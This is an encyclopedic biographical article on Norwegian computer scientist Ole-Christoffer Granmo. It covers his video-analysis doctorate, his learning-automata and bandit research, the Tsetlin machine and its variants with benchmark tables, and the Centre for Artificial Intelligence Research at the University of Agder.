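# Ole-Christoffer Granmo: career, research and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research at Agder

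## Education, doctorate and the turn to learning automata

Ole-Christoffer Granmo (born 26 August 1974) is a Norwegian computer scientist, professor at the University of Agder in Grimstad and founding director of its Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR). He is best known for the Tsetlin machine (2018), a machine learning method that makes predictions using logical rules. His earlier research was mainly on the automatic analysis of video, the subject of his doctorate, and on learning automata, which are very simple decision-making algorithms that improve by trial and error.

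Granmo grew up in Skien. According to *About the author*, the biographical page on the Tsetlin machine website, he discovered programming at ten, when he got his first computer, and received his master's degree in 1999 and his PhD in 2004, both from the University of Oslo. His staff page at the University of Agder has almost the same text, so it is not independent confirmation. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula separately lists his thesis, *Toward Controlling Accuracy and Timelines in Video Content Analysis* (2004), under Oslo's Department of Informatics. "Timelines" is almost certainly a mistake for "timeliness", which appears in the title of a related 2003 paper.

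By March 2004 Granmo was publishing from Agder University College in Grimstad, which became the University of Agder in 2007. A journal article from that year lists the college as his address, and a conference paper from December 2008 lists the university.

### The doctoral work on video

A program that analyses live video must produce accurate results on time. It normally has at least 40 milliseconds per frame to compute features (measurements such as the amount of motion in one part of the picture) and infer from them what is happening, for instance whether a person is walking or running. Computing more features usually makes the results more accurate but also delays them.

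In 2000, Granmo wrote a technical report at Oslo with Frank Eliassen and Olav Lysne, *Dynamic Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks and Particle Filters for Flexible Resource-Aware Content-Based Indexing*. The three presented a conference paper on the same subject in 2001. Viktor Eide then joined them, and in *Supporting timeliness and accuracy in distributed real-time content-based video analysis* (2003), the four described a system that let users specify how fast and how accurate the analysis had to be. Its design allowed the work to be spread over many machines. Eide's own Oslo thesis, *Exploiting Event-Based Communication for Real-Time Distributed and Parallel Video Content Analysis* (2005), came a year after Granmo's.

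The clearest statement of Granmo's part in this work is a paper he wrote alone, *Parallel Hypothesis Driven Video Content Analysis* (2004). Its central idea is to compute only the features that are worth their price. The program holds a probability for each possible state of the scene, say each position of a moving object. The spread of those probabilities has an entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: four equally likely positions make 2 bits, two make 1 bit, and certainty makes 0. For every feature F the program estimates how much uncertainty about the hypothesis H would remain, on average, after computing F. It then divides the expected drop by the processing cost:

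efficiency(F) = (entropy of H − expected entropy of H given F) / cost(F)

Suppose the uncertainty is 2 bits. A feature that would reduce it to 1 bit but require 4 units of computation scores 0.25. A feature that would reduce it only to 1.5 bits but require 1 unit scores 0.5, so the program picks the second, although it reveals less. The rule scores each feature separately, so two features that reveal the same thing can both rank high. An earlier experiment by Granmo and Finn Verner Jensen took such overlaps into account. Selecting features then took more computation, but in a simple setting the experiment still ran at 55 frames a second on one 933 MHz processor.

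Granmo used a particle filter to follow an object from frame to frame. The filter keeps a set of weighted guesses ("particles") about the scene, drops unlikely ones and copies likely ones. More particles give better tracking but take more computing, so he split them among several machines on a local network. Splitting them made tracking less reliable. In his simulation, an object crossed a grid of 8 by 8 squares, and the model gave each move it made a probability of only 0.04. With 128 particles, the chance that none of them matches such a move is 0.96 to the power of 128, about 0.005. With 16 particles it is about 0.52, so an isolated small filter loses the object roughly every other step. Granmo therefore had each filter broadcast its best particle to all the others after every frame.

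Across 1,000 simulated runs, eight filters of 16 particles each that exchanged their best guesses tracked the object better than one filter of 128 particles. Granmo called this surprising and suggested an explanation from genetic algorithms, where partly separated populations stay more varied, but he left the full study for later. Selecting only 16 of the 64 motion features to compute did not significantly reduce accuracy, and 8 were still enough for fairly accurate tracking. Seven features could no longer surround the object, so the filters soon lost it.

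Granmo measured speed with a different program, which extracted and classified features without selecting them. Its speed rose from 5 frames a second on one machine to 25 on five. The benefits of selecting features and of adding machines were therefore tested separately, and the simulated object was a single case, made difficult on purpose. Granmo returned to video once more in *Real-Time Video Content Analysis* (2006), written with Eide, Eliassen and Jørgen Michaelsen, which again dealt with trading one kind of quality for another.

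### Learning automata and bandit problems

The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Ole-Christoffer Granmo*, lists his first papers on learning automata in 2006, two years after his doctorate, when he was at Agder. They dealt with a problem similar to the one in his video work, which was how to use a limited resource. In the video work he had studied which measurements to make with limited computing time, and now he studied which web pages to visit when visits were limited. The video program could calculate the value of a measurement from a model of the scene, whereas an automaton has to learn by trial and error.

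A learning automaton repeatedly picks one of a few actions and adjusts its choices after each reward or penalty. It learns about its surroundings only from the outcomes of those choices. One classic type, the linear reward-inaction automaton, stores a probability for each action. If two actions start at 0.5 each and the step is one tenth, a reward for the first closes a tenth of the gap between 0.5 and 1, so its probability rises to 0.55 and the other falls to 0.45. A penalty changes nothing. In *A Generic Solution to Multi-Armed Bernoulli Bandit Problems Based on Random Sampling*, which Granmo co-wrote, Norheim, Brådland and colleagues (2010) state the guarantee that researchers in the field value in such designs. With a suitable setting and enough trials, the expected reward comes as close as one likes to that of the best action. A small step makes the automaton slow to learn, while a large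 one makes it more likely to settle permanently on the wrong action.

In 1961 the Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin devised a simpler kind of learning automaton. A Tsetlin automaton stores no probabilities, only its position in a fixed row of memory states. In a six-state automaton, for example, states 1 to 3 mean action A and states 4 to 6 mean action B. A reward moves the automaton one state away from the middle, or leaves it in place if it is already at the end. A penalty moves it one state towards the other action. An automaton that starts in state 3 performs A. A penalty moves it to state 4, so it switches to B, and two rewards then take it to state 6. Another penalty moves it back to 5, where it still performs B, and it would take two more penalties in a row to return it to A. Its position therefore records how well the current action has been doing. With a longer row, a few unlucky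 penalties are less likely to make the automaton abandon a good action, but it also takes longer to leave a bad one.

The standard test for such devices is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and tries to learn which is best. A player who always pulls the arm that looks best may never discover a better one, but pulling a worse arm to test it lowers the expected winnings. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the expected winnings from always pulling the best arm minus the expected winnings from the arms the player actually chose. If two arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and the player spends 20 of 100 pulls on the worse one, the regret is 20 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 6.

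### Dividing limited resources: the work with Oommen

Granmo's main collaborator in this field was B. John Oommen of Carleton University in Ottawa, who had published on learning automata since at least 1986. dblp lists 49 joint entries from 2006 to 2020, but the true number is higher because it omits at least one of their 2006 papers. They wrote about routing in computer networks, tracking changing statistics and, most persistently, the fractional knapsack problem.

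In that problem, someone fills a bag of fixed size with fractions of different materials to maximise the total value. If every litre of a material has the same known value, this is easy to solve by taking the most valuable material until it runs out, then the next. The nonlinear version is harder because each further litre of the same material adds less value than the one before. Granmo and Oommen took up a still harder case, in which the values are not known beforehand and each trial gives only a noisy indication of them.

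Two practical examples came from the web. The first was a monitoring service that had to detect as many changes to web pages as possible with a limited number of visits a day. Earlier methods treated the behaviour of the pages as known and fixed. In *Determining Optimal Polling Frequency Using a Learning Automata-based Solution* (2006), Granmo, Oommen, Svein Arild Myrer and Morten Goodwin Olsen objected that in practice one must often treat the web as random and unknown. In the second example, Granmo and Oommen's *On Allocating Limited Sampling Resources Using a Learning Automata-based Solution* (2006), the task was to estimate the share of pages with valid HTML on each of many websites by sampling a limited total number of pages. This example had a local origin, since Granmo had co-written a 2003 conference paper with Mikael Snaprud and others on measuring the accessibility of public websites.

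The sampling problem is circular because the best way to divide samples between sites depends on the shares of valid pages that the sampling is supposed to discover. If a share u of a site's pages is valid, an estimate of u from n random pages has a variance of u(1 − u)/n. Suppose 80 samples are to be divided between a site where half the pages are valid and one where 90 percent are, and the aim is to minimize the sum of the two variances. The best split is 50 samples for the first site and 30 for the second, which gives a total variance of 0.0080, compared with 0.0085 for an even split.

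The same four people gave a combined solution for both uses in *Learning Automata-Based Solutions to the Nonlinear Fractional Knapsack Problem* (2007). They divided the possible allocations into small steps and let a team of automata move through them in a controlled random walk, shifting a little of the resource at a time in response to feedback. The number of steps sets the precision. In their experiments, the allocation kept improving until it was nearly optimal, even when the environment changed. This matters for the web, where a quiet page can become busy within a month.

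Granmo and Oommen (2010) addressed the slow convergence of the earlier team method, the Learning Automata Knapsack Game, by splitting the problem up. *Optimal sampling for estimation with constrained resources using a learning automaton-based solution* describes a hierarchy of automata, each of which divides a resource between only two alternatives. With four websites, the top automaton divides the samples between two pairs of sites, and one automaton below it divides each pair's portion between the two sites. With 1,024 sites, it takes only ten successive divisions to get from the total to any single site. Granmo and Oommen proved that both the basic automaton and the hierarchy approach the optimal allocation in the long run. In their comparison, the hierarchy converged orders of magnitude faster than the Knapsack Game and scaled sublinearly with the number of materials. They extended the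 work on web polling in *Learning automata-based solutions to the optimal web polling problem* (2011).

Later researchers tried to improve on this solution. Yazidi (2018), who had earlier written several papers with Granmo and Oommen, credited them with the first reported optimal solution, but objected that the hierarchy took extra effort to implement and offered a simpler method without it. Yazidi, Hammer and Jonassen (2019) proposed another alternative in *Two-time scale learning automata*. Work on the problem has stayed within a fairly small group of researchers.

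From 2007, Granmo and Noureddine Bouhmala also published on using automata to solve the satisfiability problem, where the task is to find true-or-false values for variables that make a whole logical formula true. An automaton with two actions suits the task because each variable has two possible values.

### The Bayesian learning automaton

Both classic automata described above have a parameter that the user must set: the step size in the reward-inaction automaton and the number of memory states in the Tsetlin automaton. The setting trades speed against accuracy, and the right value depends on the problem. Granmo developed the Bayesian learning automaton, which has no such parameter. He introduced it for two-armed bandits in *A Bayesian Learning Automaton for Solving Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit Problems* (2008) and gave the full account in *Solving two‐armed Bernoulli bandit problems using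 a Bayesian learning automaton* (2010), writing both papers alone. He worked with Oommen, Thomas Norheim and Terje Brådland on the version for any number of arms.

The method needs only two counts for each arm, one of rewards and one of penalties, both starting at 1. The pair of counts defines a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each payout probability is in the light of the results so far. In every round the automaton

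1. draws one random number from each arm's curve,
2. pulls the arm with the largest number, and
3. adds 1 to that arm's reward count or penalty count.

Suppose arm A has given 8 rewards and 2 penalties, and arm B one of each. A's curve has an average of 0.75. B's has an average of 0.5 but is much wider, because two pulls provide little evidence. The number drawn from B's curve will be higher than A's in about 18 percent of rounds, so B gets further trials. If B keeps giving mostly penalties, its curve narrows around a low value and it gets fewer and fewer trials.

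That 18 percent is also the probability, given the counts, that B is the better arm. Other researchers had already proposed choosing arms in proportion to this probability, but they calculated it directly, and with more than two arms the integrals have no closed-form solution. Drawing random numbers produces the same behaviour without calculating the integrals.

Norheim and colleagues compared the method with eight other algorithms on six problems, with 1,000 repetitions of 100,000 pulls each. The table shows the average share of pulls that went to the best arm for four of the nine algorithms. UCB-Tuned, a strong method from outside the automata field, adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as it gets more pulls. The pursuit automaton continually estimates every arm's payout and shifts its probabilities towards the arm with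 the highest estimate. For both automata, the table shows results with the smallest of the three step sizes the team tried, 0.005.

| Payout of best arm / each other arm | Bayesian automaton | UCB-Tuned | Pursuit | Reward-inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms: 0.90 / 0.60 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 2 arms: 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| 2 arms: 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
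| 10 arms: 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| 10 arms: 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| 10 arms: 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.924 | 0.951 |

With two arms, the better methods perform almost equally, and the pursuit automaton leads by a thousandth on one problem. The differences are clearer with ten arms. On the 0.90 / 0.80 problem, the Bayesian automaton has a regret of about 120 rewards over the whole run, against roughly 230 for UCB-Tuned and 600 for the reward-inaction automaton. The reward-inaction automaton is also sensitive to its step size. Raising the step from 0.005 to 0.05 reduces its share of best pulls on the same problem from 0.940 to 0.378, because in many runs it locks onto an inferior arm. On the noisiest ten-armed problem, UCB-Tuned keeps a slight lead. The team calls the Bayesian automaton "superior in general", which is fair for these six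 problems if it means that the automaton is never far from the best and needs no tuning.

In his 2010 article on the two-armed bandit problem, Granmo also proved that the automaton ends up pulling only the best arm with a probability as close to 1 as desired. He reported good results in the Goore game, a test of cooperation in which many players vote yes or no without consulting each other. Each player's chance of a reward depends on the overall share of yes votes.

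The principle behind the method dates to 1933, when William R. Thompson proposed choosing each option with the probability that it is the best. Norheim and colleagues' belief that theirs was the first method for many arms to use Bayesian estimates efficiently therefore needs qualifying. The procedure of drawing one sample per arm and pulling the arm with the largest is now called Thompson sampling. Granmo used that name in the titles of his papers from 2011, beginning with one written with Neha Gupta and Ashok Agrawala on bandits whose payouts change over time. The original automaton handled such changes poorly because it never discards old results. Granmo and Stian Berg had already published one remedy in 2010, replacing the Beta curves with Kalman filters, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

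## The Tsetlin machine and the work built on it

In April 2018 Granmo published a method that makes large numbers of Tsetlin automata learn together. An undated Science Norway article, *Can a Norwegian invention revolutionise artificial intelligence?*, recounts that he "stumbled upon" Tsetlin's 1961 method, which Tsetlin called the rat brain, and realised it was what he needed. Granmo told the outlet that others had seen the automaton as slow and had overlooked that several could be combined. His publications suggest the discovery was less sudden than "stumbled" implies. By 2018 he had published on learning automata for twelve years and had already used teams of them on knapsack and satisfiability problems.

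Large teams of automata had a known weakness, which Granmo (2018), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, calls the vanishing signal-to-noise ratio. Each automaton's rewards depend on the actions of all the others, which are partly random. The larger the team, the less information a reward carries about the automaton's own action. Giving each automaton more memory states helps, but it makes learning impractically slow. Granmo instead gave each automaton the small, local task of deciding whether one literal belongs in one rule.

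### From yes-or-no inputs to votes

The machine accepts only yes-or-no inputs, so the user must first turn other data into bits. For images of handwritten digits, Granmo replaced each grey pixel with 1 or 0 according to a threshold. Every input gives two literals, the input itself and its negation. A clause joins some of these literals with AND, so it is true only if all of them are true. A clause for recognising cars might read "has wheels AND NOT has wings".

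Each clause has its own team of automata, one per literal, and each automaton chooses whether to include or exclude its literal. A clause needs four automata for two inputs and 1,568 for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. The 40,000 clauses that Granmo used for digits therefore had about 63 million automata in total.

Half of the clauses vote for a class and half vote against it. Each clause casts one vote, but only when it is true for the input. The machine assigns the input to the class if it gets at least as many votes for as against. When there are several classes, each has its own clauses, and the machine picks the class with the largest margin of votes for over votes against.

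Exclusive-or (XOR) is a standard test, because the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and neither input alone gives any clue. Four clauses solve it. On the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 they vote as follows:

| Clause | Votes | On input (1,0) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND NOT x2 | for | true | +1 |
| NOT x1 AND x2 | for | false | 0 |
| x1 AND x2 | against | false | 0 |
| NOT x1 AND NOT x2 | against | false | 0 |

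The sum is +1, so the answer is yes. For the input (1,1), only the third clause is true, so the sum is −1 and the answer is no. Granmo's machine learned these four clauses in one of his experiments.

### Two kinds of feedback

Training goes through labelled examples one at a time. When an example belongs to the class, the clauses that vote for the class can receive Type I feedback, which makes them match frequent patterns. Its strength depends on a setting called specificity, or s:

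- If the clause is true, the automaton of each true literal moves one state towards "include" with probability (s − 1)/s. The automaton of each false literal moves one state towards "exclude" with probability 1/s.
- If the clause is false, every automaton moves one state towards "exclude" with probability 1/s. This gradually loosens the clause until it matches something.

When an example does not belong to the class, the same clauses can receive Type II feedback, which corrects those that wrongly match the example. In these clauses, the automaton of every excluded literal that is false moves one state towards "include". Once a clause includes a false literal, it no longer matches the example. For clauses that vote against the class, the two types of feedback are swapped.

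Suppose an XOR clause that votes "for" contains only x1. The clause is correctly true on (1,0), where Type I feedback pushes NOT x2 towards inclusion. It is also true on (1,1), where it should be false, so Type II feedback pushes both NOT x1 and NOT x2 towards inclusion. Including NOT x1 would create a contradiction, but Type I feedback on (1,0) pushes it back towards exclusion. The result is the correct clause, "x1 AND NOT x2".

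The specificity s determines how long clauses become. Let f be the share of the class's examples that a clause would match with a given literal in it. Type I feedback pushes the literal in at an average rate of f(s − 1)/s and out at (1 − f)/s. The difference is f − 1/s, so the literal tends to stay if the clause still matches more than 1/s of the examples. With s = 4 the limit is a quarter of the examples, and with s = 40 one in forty, which allows much longer and narrower clauses.

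These rules alone would let too many clauses learn the same common pattern, so Granmo added a voting target, T. For an example of the class, each clause gets feedback with probability (T − v)/2T, where v is the vote sum limited to the range from −T to T. If T = 4 and v = 2, the probability is (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25. It is 1 when v = −4 and 0 when v = 4. For an example outside the class, the probability is (T + v)/2T, so v = 2 gives 0.75. Once the vote sum for an example of the class reaches T, no clause gets feedback from it, and the clauses that have not learned its pattern remain free to learn others. Granmo took this idea from his knapsack research, treating the clauses as a limited resource to be divided among the patterns.

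### The 2018 experiments

Granmo compared the Tsetlin machine with established methods on five data sets. The table gives average accuracy on test data, in percent. A support vector machine separates classes by the widest possible margin, and logistic regression adds up weighted inputs.

| Data set | Tsetlin machine | Neural network | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
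| Iris flowers (150 examples) | 95.0 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| Small handwritten digits | 95.7 | 93.5 | 50.5 | 94.0 |
| Moves in the board game Axis & Allies | 87.7 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| Noisy XOR | 99.3 | 95.4 | 58.0 | 49.8 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 98.2 | 98.6 | – | 91.5 |

The noisy XOR test best shows what the design can do. Granmo hid the two relevant inputs among ten random ones and flipped 40 percent of the training labels, and 20 clauses still recovered the rule almost perfectly. He chose s = 3.9 from a plot of accuracy, and that value fits the calculation above. With the flipped labels, a correct clause matches 30 percent of the examples labelled "yes" and a wrong one such as "x1 AND x2" matches 20 percent. The limit of 1/3.9, about 26 percent, lies between them.

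The other results need more caution. Granmo tuned the rival methods only lightly. On small digits, the support vector machine scored 100 percent on the training data but 50.5 percent on the test data, probably because of a poor setting. On Axis & Allies, the Tsetlin machine's lead over the neural network is within the margin of error, and it needed 10,000 clauses to predict one bit of the best move. The MNIST comparison uses plain neural networks. The best published result at the time, with various enhancements, was 99.79 percent.

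### Images and graphs

The original machine applies each clause to a whole image, so a clause that has learned a curve in one corner does not recognise it in another. In *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues (2019) instead apply each clause to every 10-by-10 patch of the image. A clause is true if it matches at least one patch. The patch's coordinates are also inputs, so a clause can specify where in the image its pattern must appear. During training, the machine picks one matching patch at random and bases the clause's feedback on it. Granmo was the first of the six authors.

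Average accuracy on MNIST was 99.33 percent, with a peak of 99.4 percent, up from 98.57 percent for the plain machine in the same comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, average accuracy rose from 90.09 to 91.18 percent. A small version with 250 clauses per class still reached 98.82 percent on MNIST and took up 127 kilobytes, compared with 19,352 kilobytes for a ResNet, a deep image network.

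The graph version, first published in 2025, extends the method to data with connections, such as sequences and networks. In *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026) divide each clause into layers. If the first layer matches one node of the graph, that node sends a message to its neighbours, and the next layer can use the message as a literal. A two-layer clause can therefore require that a letter and both its neighbours are A. On a task of finding three As in a row, four such clauses reached 100 percent on test data. Granmo was again the first author, with fourteen co-authors.

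On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the graph version scored 70.28 percent against 66.42 percent for a convolutional machine, a gain of 3.86 percentage points that is highlighted in the paper's abstract. This gain is little evidence for layered clauses, because the team left the image patches unconnected, so no messages passed between them, and gave the graph version colour information that the convolutional one lacked. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the graph version was slightly worse. The results on viral DNA are better evidence for the graph approach, because the graph version was competitive with a graph neural network in accuracy and trained about 2.5 times faster.

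### Speed and software

Adding up the votes slows training, because every clause must finish before any can receive feedback. In *Massively Parallel and Asynchronous Tsetlin Machine Architecture Supporting Almost Constant-Time Scaling*, Abeyrathna, Bhattarai and colleagues (2020) removed this wait by storing the latest vote sum with each training example. Each clause can then learn in its own thread, though the sum it uses may be out of date. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021. Its eight authors are listed alphabetically and declare equal contributions, and Granmo is the corresponding author.

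Classification tasks ran up to 50 times faster, and training time stayed almost constant from 20 to 7,000 clauses. Accuracy mostly stayed within the normal variation between runs. Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because the comparison is between a graphics processor and a single core of an ordinary processor.

Granmo released the original code under an open licence, and several software libraries followed. In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) presented a version for PyTorch, a software framework that many neural network researchers use. The library processes examples in batches and prints what it has learned as rules, such as "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1". Thambawita and Halvorsen work at SimulaMet, a Norwegian research centre.

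On ten benchmarks it roughly matched the accuracy of the older libraries. On the eight larger ones it trained 2.4 to 10.9 times faster than the fastest existing GPU library. But large batches can reduce accuracy. On a two-dimensional XOR task, it fell from 99.6 percent with one example at a time to 92.5 percent with batches of 100. The team used published settings without tuning and reported accuracy after the final round of training rather than the best one, a stricter test than many earlier papers applied.

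### What the theory has proved

In 2018 Granmo described training as a game in which each automaton is a player. He argued that the correct clauses are the game's Nash equilibria, where no single player gains by switching its choice, so training cannot settle on a wrong answer. He only sketched a proof that the whole machine reaches such an equilibrium.

Proofs for simple cases came later, in two papers Granmo co-authored. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that two clauses are enough to learn XOR with probability 1, given unlimited training. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR Operators* (Jiao, Zhang and Granmo, 2021) did the same for those two operators.

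Whether the Tsetlin machine converges on AND with more than two inputs remained an open question. *Generalized Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines* (Belaid, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) took up this general case. Granmo was the fourth of its six authors, and ML Anthology's list of his publications says the final version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. The paper analyzes Probabilistic Concept Learning, a simplified relative of the Tsetlin machine with its own feedback rules. The team calls the result a stepping stone, and it does not by itself prove Granmo's general claim about the original machine.

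### Can people read the result?

Granmo's main argument for the method is that its models are inherently interpretable. This is clearly true of the four XOR clauses, but less clearly true of a machine with thousands of clauses, each containing dozens of literals.

A Tsetlin machine can produce long clauses even when the pattern is simple. In *A Tsetlin Machine with Multigranular Clauses*, Gorji, Granmo and colleagues (2019) give the example of "x1 AND NOT x2", which matches a quarter of the inputs. With a specificity of s = 16, the machine may add two irrelevant literals, and it then needs four clauses to cover a pattern that one clause could express. To fix this, they gave each clause a different specificity.

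Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023) proposed a more direct remedy in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*. Granmo is one of the paper's eleven authors, who are listed alphabetically. The user sets a maximum number of literals per clause. When a clause exceeds it, Type I feedback pushes literals only towards exclusion until the clause is short enough. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of literals per clause in brackets. BBC Sports contains news articles, and IMDb contains film reviews. In CIFAR-2 the machine tells animals from vehicles, and in Hex it predicts the winner of a board game.

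| Data set | No limit | Limit of 8 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Sports | 94.1 (44.1) | 99.1 (1.9) | 98.7 (1.6) |
| IMDb | 84.2 (27.0) | 82.0 (1.4) | 81.6 (1.1) |
| MNIST | 98.3 (47.7) | 98.4 (5.8) | 92.1 (1.0) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.3 (40.3) | 99.2 (7.1) | 40.9 (18.6) |
| CIFAR-2 | 94.2 (60.4) | 91.2 (6.8) | 69.8 (30.8) |
| Hex | 81.4 (13.8) | 79.5 (4.2) | 67.6 (2.7) |

A limit of eight literals per clause reduces accuracy little or not at all on most of these tasks, and improves it on BBC Sports. Accuracy falls by about two points on IMDb and Hex and three on CIFAR-2. A limit of one is too strict for images, because a convolutional clause also needs literals to specify its position. With that limit, some clauses exceed it because Type II feedback keeps adding literals to make the pattern accurate.

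Even short clauses can be too numerous to read, and the text and image tests used thousands of them. On MNIST, with a limit of four literals per clause, cutting the number of clauses from 8,000 to 250 lowers accuracy from 98.3 to 96.0 percent. A person could read 250 clauses of about two literals each, but a literal such as "this pixel is white" means little without the rest of the image.

The same paper includes a small test of whether a human could recognise the learned patterns, using only the digits 0 and 1, which is an easy case. Without a limit, the evaluator recognised 87 percent of the clauses that voted for a group of images but only 34 percent of those that voted against it. With the best of three limits, the shares were 89 and 39 percent, but these differences are within the variation between runs.

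Software can summarise a large Tsetlin machine by showing how much each input contributes to the votes. This is useful, but it leaves out which inputs must occur together, and it resembles existing methods for neural networks. Robert Jenssen, a machine learning professor at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, told Science Norway that researchers can calculate which parts of the input a neural network prioritises, though he said he did not know the Tsetlin machine well. The Tsetlin machine still has the advantage that anyone can inspect the exact rules behind a decision, but that advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows.

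### Use by other groups and comparison with neural networks

Groups outside Agder also develop the method. Rudin, Keren and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University in Israel spread the inputs over a network of devices, each with its own Tsetlin machine (*Autonomous Collaborative Learning Among an Ensemble of Tsetlin Machines with Consensus-Based Inference*, 2026). Neighbouring devices exchange the outputs of their rules but not their raw data, then agree on an answer. The network's accuracy was comparable to a central model's.

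*Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) uses the machine for recourse, which means working out what a person could change to get a different decision from a model. *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network* (2026) applies the machine's rules in a physical system driven by heat. It wrongly credits Tsetlin with inventing the machine itself in the 1960s.

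The clearest comparisons with neural networks come from the convolutional paper and the ICML paper. The table gives accuracy in percent. DistilBERT and BERT are language models trained beforehand on large amounts of text, while fastText is a simpler method of representing words as numbers.

| Task | Tsetlin machine | Simpler neural method | Stronger neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.3 | 99.1 (four-layer network) | 99.6 (ResNet type) |
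| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 91.2 | 90.7 (four-layer network) | 92.0 (ResNet type) |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, old Japanese script | 96.1 | 95.1 (four-layer network) | 97.8 (ResNet type) |
| IMDb film reviews | 90.5 | 89.5 (CNN-BiLSTM) | 92.8 (DistilBERT) |
| "Apple": fruit or company | 95.1 | 96.3 (fastText) | 99.0 (BERT) |
| "Java": island or programming language | 97.5 | 98.7 (fastText) | 99.6 (BERT) |

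Many of the figures for neural networks come from other publications, so small differences mean little. Still, the Tsetlin machine consistently performs about as well as small networks and worse than stronger ones. It did better on two tasks that involved predicting numbers. On bicycle rentals its average error was 23.9, against 27.4 for a neural network, and on blog comments it was 3.9, against 7.2.

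The gap is much wider on harder images. The graph version reached 70 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while deep networks passed 95 percent in the 2010s. Granmo told Science Norway that the method's developers must "catch up with 20–30 years of research".

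## The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and its people

CAIR, the centre that Granmo directs, opened on the University of Agder's Grimstad campus on 2 March 2017, a year before he published the Tsetlin machine. It belongs to the Department of Information and Communication Technology. CAIR's staff page, *Work With Us*, lists Granmo as founding director and Morten Goodwin as co-founder and deputy director. According to the university's *Opening*, the centre began with 13 researchers who had used the same techniques in different fields. It also had two philosophers to examine ethical questions, such as how a self-driving car should behave in an accident. The university's *CAIR* (2024) instead gives 14 researchers at the start, and a university timeline from late 2018 puts the founding in April 2017.

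The university gave no start-up budget when it announced the centre. The Research Council of Norway funded two early projects. In one, from May 2017 to April 2020, the power company Agder Energi and the university tried to teach computers to run hydropower production. In the other, the research institute SINTEF led work on a chatbot to advise young people on mental health.

CAIR received more money in November 2018, when the university's board made it a priority research centre and approved eight powerful computers at a total cost of tens of millions of kroner. At the same time, CAIR set up House of CAIR, a partnership with researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Newcastle, Groningen, Luleå, Ottawa and Pittsburgh. About 300 guests attended its launch on 7 February 2019, according to the University of Agder's *Full house for the opening of House of CAIR*. One speaker, the Newcastle engineer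 Alex Yakovlev, described the event as the opening of CAIR itself in *Talking at the AI Workshop held at the Center for AI Research*, but the centre was then almost two years old.

The largest known gift came from a regional bank, Sparebanken Sør. The University of Agder's *Investing 35 million in green and democratic AI technology*, an undated article from 2022 or later, describes a five-year initiative to which the bank gave 26.9 million kroner. The money was for four supercomputers and two research fellows, and the university paid for two more supercomputers. By then CAIR had 34 researchers, 20 of them research fellows, and about 60 master's students.

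### Aims then and now

Granmo presented the centre's aims in a set of slides, *Artificial intelligence* (2018), which list three themes: machines that explore, experiment and learn; drawing knowledge from large amounts of information; and communicating in natural language. The cover date is 12 March 2018, but the file name contains 2019, and the slides discuss House of CAIR, which did not exist until November 2018.

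The University of Agder repeated these themes when it advertised a professorship to strengthen CAIR, with applications due by 31 March 2019. According to the advertisement, CAIR had 25 researchers, who had done their best work in nine fields, including bandit algorithms, deep neural networks and learning automata. The Tsetlin machine had its own section in Granmo's slides, but it was not among those nine fields or the six from which applicants needed at least three.

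The centre now presents itself mainly through the Tsetlin machine. CAIR sums up its research as "Green and Transparent. For All." Granmo's research group there aims to create artificial general intelligence that uses very little power and learns only through transparent logic. That goal is distant, as the Tsetlin machine still performs worse than ordinary neural networks on small photographs. CAIR's early web page was equally ambitious, describing the centre as "seeking superintelligence".

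Granmo's own list of 11 projects shows the same change. Five are about chatbots, hydropower or evacuation planning with smartphones, and those with known dates began in the centre's first years. The other six are about Tsetlin machines or energy-efficient hardware.

Of the centre's four research groups, only Granmo's works solely on Tsetlin machines. Goodwin heads the applied AI group and works mainly on deep neural networks. His projects include improving grain production with satellite data, detecting disease in fish from images, and building a national computing service for AI with a total budget of 80 million kroner. A postdoctoral researcher at the centre uses neural networks to recognise fish calls. Turgay Celik leads a group on remote sensing, and Per-Arne Andersen leads one on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards and penalties. Andersen's group combines these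 methods with the Tsetlin machine.

Goodwin is probably the "Morten Goodwin Olsen" who wrote about web polling and the knapsack problem with Granmo in 2006 and 2007. The unusual pair of first names and the shared collaborator suggest this, though his CAIR profile does not mention the surname Olsen.

Several of Granmo's other co-authors have ties to the centre:

- Lei Jiao, a professor who took his doctorate at Agder in 2012, works on the theory of the Tsetlin machine, including the convergence proofs, and on its uses in language processing, communication networks and energy systems.
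- Xuan Zhang, who worked with him on those proofs, took her doctorate at Agder in 2015. She is a senior researcher at the research institute NORCE as well as at CAIR.
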